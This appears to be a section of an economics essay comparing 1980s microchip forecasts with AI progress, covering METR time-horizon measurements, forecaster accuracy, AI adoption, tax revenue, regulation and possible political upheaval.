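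The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

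A week-long horizon does not mean that AI can do a week of anyone's job. METR compares AI with a newcomer to a project, and its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Real work is messier:

- In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.
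- METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 and 41 times too long.

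A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark figures in a year and a half. Naam finds they are growing much more slowly, so the delay could be far longer. If he is right, judgement and messy problems are protecting office workers much as non-routine work did in the 1980s.

AI might also remove the obstacle by speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times.

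METR also ran a small trial in which it randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Because the outcome was easy to measure, the trial could not test whether AI helps researchers choose what to work on. Engineers in the 1980s also used computers to design chips, but microchips could not suggest experiments or write the programs to run them.

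### Have forecasters been underestimating AI?

On technical abilities, expert panels mostly have. The table gives forecasts with a clear outcome:

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Achieved in July 2025 |
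| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
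| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the tournament that produced the 2022 forecasts. Superforecasters have excellent records of predicting world events, yet giving a 2.3 per cent chance to an event that then happens earns a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave it 24.6 per cent. The same forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology.

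Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), AI solved one the following year by proving that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up".

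Even people who work on AI have underestimated how fast it would improve. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, and within weeks METR measured about 12 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic.

Some AI forecasts have been too optimistic. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey, reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close on most tests and too optimistic on one. By September, four of the five attention-grabbing predictions by famous people settled in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter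 than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it will find many that were too bold.

The robot experts of the early 1980s forecast 1.4 to 4.1 times as many American robots for 1990 as there turned out to be. In the AI Digest survey, by contrast, the median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Revenue is a fairer comparison with robot numbers than test scores are, because it also depends on firms paying for the technology.

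Robot experts and AI forecasters would both have done better by following the recent trend. Robot experts expected growth to speed up, but it slowed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he often placed his AI forecasts halfway between the fast recent trend and the slower old one, but the fast trend continued. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended the trend beat the individual forecasters.

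Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, and they were right. So a person could have been badly wrong about what AI would do in mathematics and still have been right not to worry about jobs through 2026.

### A billion users in under four years

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. No technology of the microchip period spread to so many people so fast. Minitel took about a decade to reach 6.5 million terminals, even though the French state gave them away.

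People took up AI quickly in large part because they already had telephones and internet connections, so they didn't need to buy or install anything. A robot, by contrast, needed conveyors, guards and a programmer. User numbers are therefore a poor guide to job losses, since they include anyone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Businesses have adopted AI about as fast as British factories adopted microchips.

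AI might still shorten the slow part of diffusion. A lack of qualified staff held back many British factories in the 1980s. An AI agent that can connect a firm's old databases and train its staff would reduce that obstacle, which a microchip could not do. The agent would not settle who is responsible for its mistakes or persuade a manager to give up a department.

### Taxes and the power of governments

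Computers helped governments after 1980 mainly by improving their records of wages and benefits. Relying on wage records could become a problem if wages shrink, because personal income tax and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in rich countries, and most of that comes from pay.

Suppose a country produces 100, of which wages are 60 and capital income is 40. If the government taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, it collects 24 + 8 = 32. AI then triples output to 300, while wages fall to 45 and capital income rises to 255. The government now collects 18 + 51 = 69 and can easily compensate those who lost. But if the extra profits go to foreign companies that it can't tax, it collects only 18 + 8 = 26, when more of its people need help.

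Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* proposes giving workers a small share of the rapidly growing output. Both ideas require a government that can tax the owners. The United States could tax them more easily than most of Europe, which rents much of its computing from three American companies. Data centres are harder to move than profits, so a country that hosts them has some power over their owners.

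Governments have gained new powers over AI companies. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September, according to Todd, so it could be fined up to about $2 billion. The power to keep a model out of the European market probably matters more to such a company than the fine.

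American law is further behind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and one would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Expertise has improved since 1978, when the British inquiry into jobs had three staff. Britain now has an AI Security Institute whose researchers test new models. But outsiders still learn mostly what companies let them learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could demand such evidence, but would still need people able to interpret it, whom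 the companies are also trying to hire.

AI could also make a determined government more powerful than computers did. Nora and Minc doubted that total state control would work, partly because a state's many offices have conflicting aims. Human officials, soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI systems doing the same jobs might all follow one instruction, which would remove a safeguard that Nora and Minc took for granted. Planners would still lack the information that prices and complaints provide, unless AI could gather it another way.

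### Would people revolt this time?

The microchip did not lead to upheaval, largely because it did not put masses of people out of work. Where unemployment was high for other reasons, as in Sunderland, most people became quieter. A forecaster could reasonably expect the same from AI.

But language models put different people at risk: graduates in offices, who vote more than most and know how to organise. In earlier studies, most of the voters who moved to the populist right still had jobs and feared losing their standing, and many professionals could come to share that fear. Restrepo expects pay to fall suddenly when software is the only thing limiting automation, which would also give people less time to retrain or retire than British clerks had.

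People might lose power at the same time. Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", but that it would not in an economy run by AGI. The printers at Wapping lost partly because their employer could print without them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments that no longer depend on workers for revenue would invest less in them, as some states that rely on oil revenue do. Norway also relies partly on oil revenue but invests heavily in its people, so much would depend on whether voters kept control of the government.

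There is little sign of upheaval so far. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did. They overestimated how much AI would worry the public even though they had underestimated its revenue by half.

### Which errors are likely to recur?

In this table, an error is likely to reverse if forecasters are now more likely to make the opposite mistake.

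| Error of 1978 to 1985 | With advanced AI | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating exposure as displacement | Likely to recur | Whether exposed occupations shrink within five years of firms adopting AI |
| Extending one firm's case to the economy | Likely to recur | Whether ordinary firms match the time savings that AI companies report |
| Ignoring links between industries | Undetermined | Whether customers spend their savings on people's work or on computing |
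| Leaving out new products and tasks | Undetermined | Whether people or AI systems do most of the work in occupations created after 2026 |
| Counting jobs that would never have existed | Likely to recur | Whether employment falls, or only grows less than projected |
| Assuming fast diffusion | Undetermined | The share of firms that have handed whole jobs to AI by 2030 |
| Blaming technology for a recession | Likely to recur in the next one | Whether jobs return when spending recovers |
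| Expecting too much of the machines | Likely to reverse | Whether AI keeps passing tests before the dates that expert panels expect |
| Expecting upheaval | Undetermined | Whether graduates who lose work organise or withdraw from politics |
| Expecting governments to steer the industry | Likely to recur | Whether a regulator has changed or blocked a leading model by 2028 |
| Overlooking how much computers would help tax offices | Undetermined; likely to reverse if wages shrink | Whether tax revenue keeps pace with output as labour's share falls |

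The direction of the undetermined errors about jobs depends largely on whether AI becomes good at work that nobody can check automatically. An early sign would be falling pay for experienced professionals in exposed occupations while demand for their services is still growing. By contrast, the pay of doctors and lawyers rose as computers took over their routine tasks.
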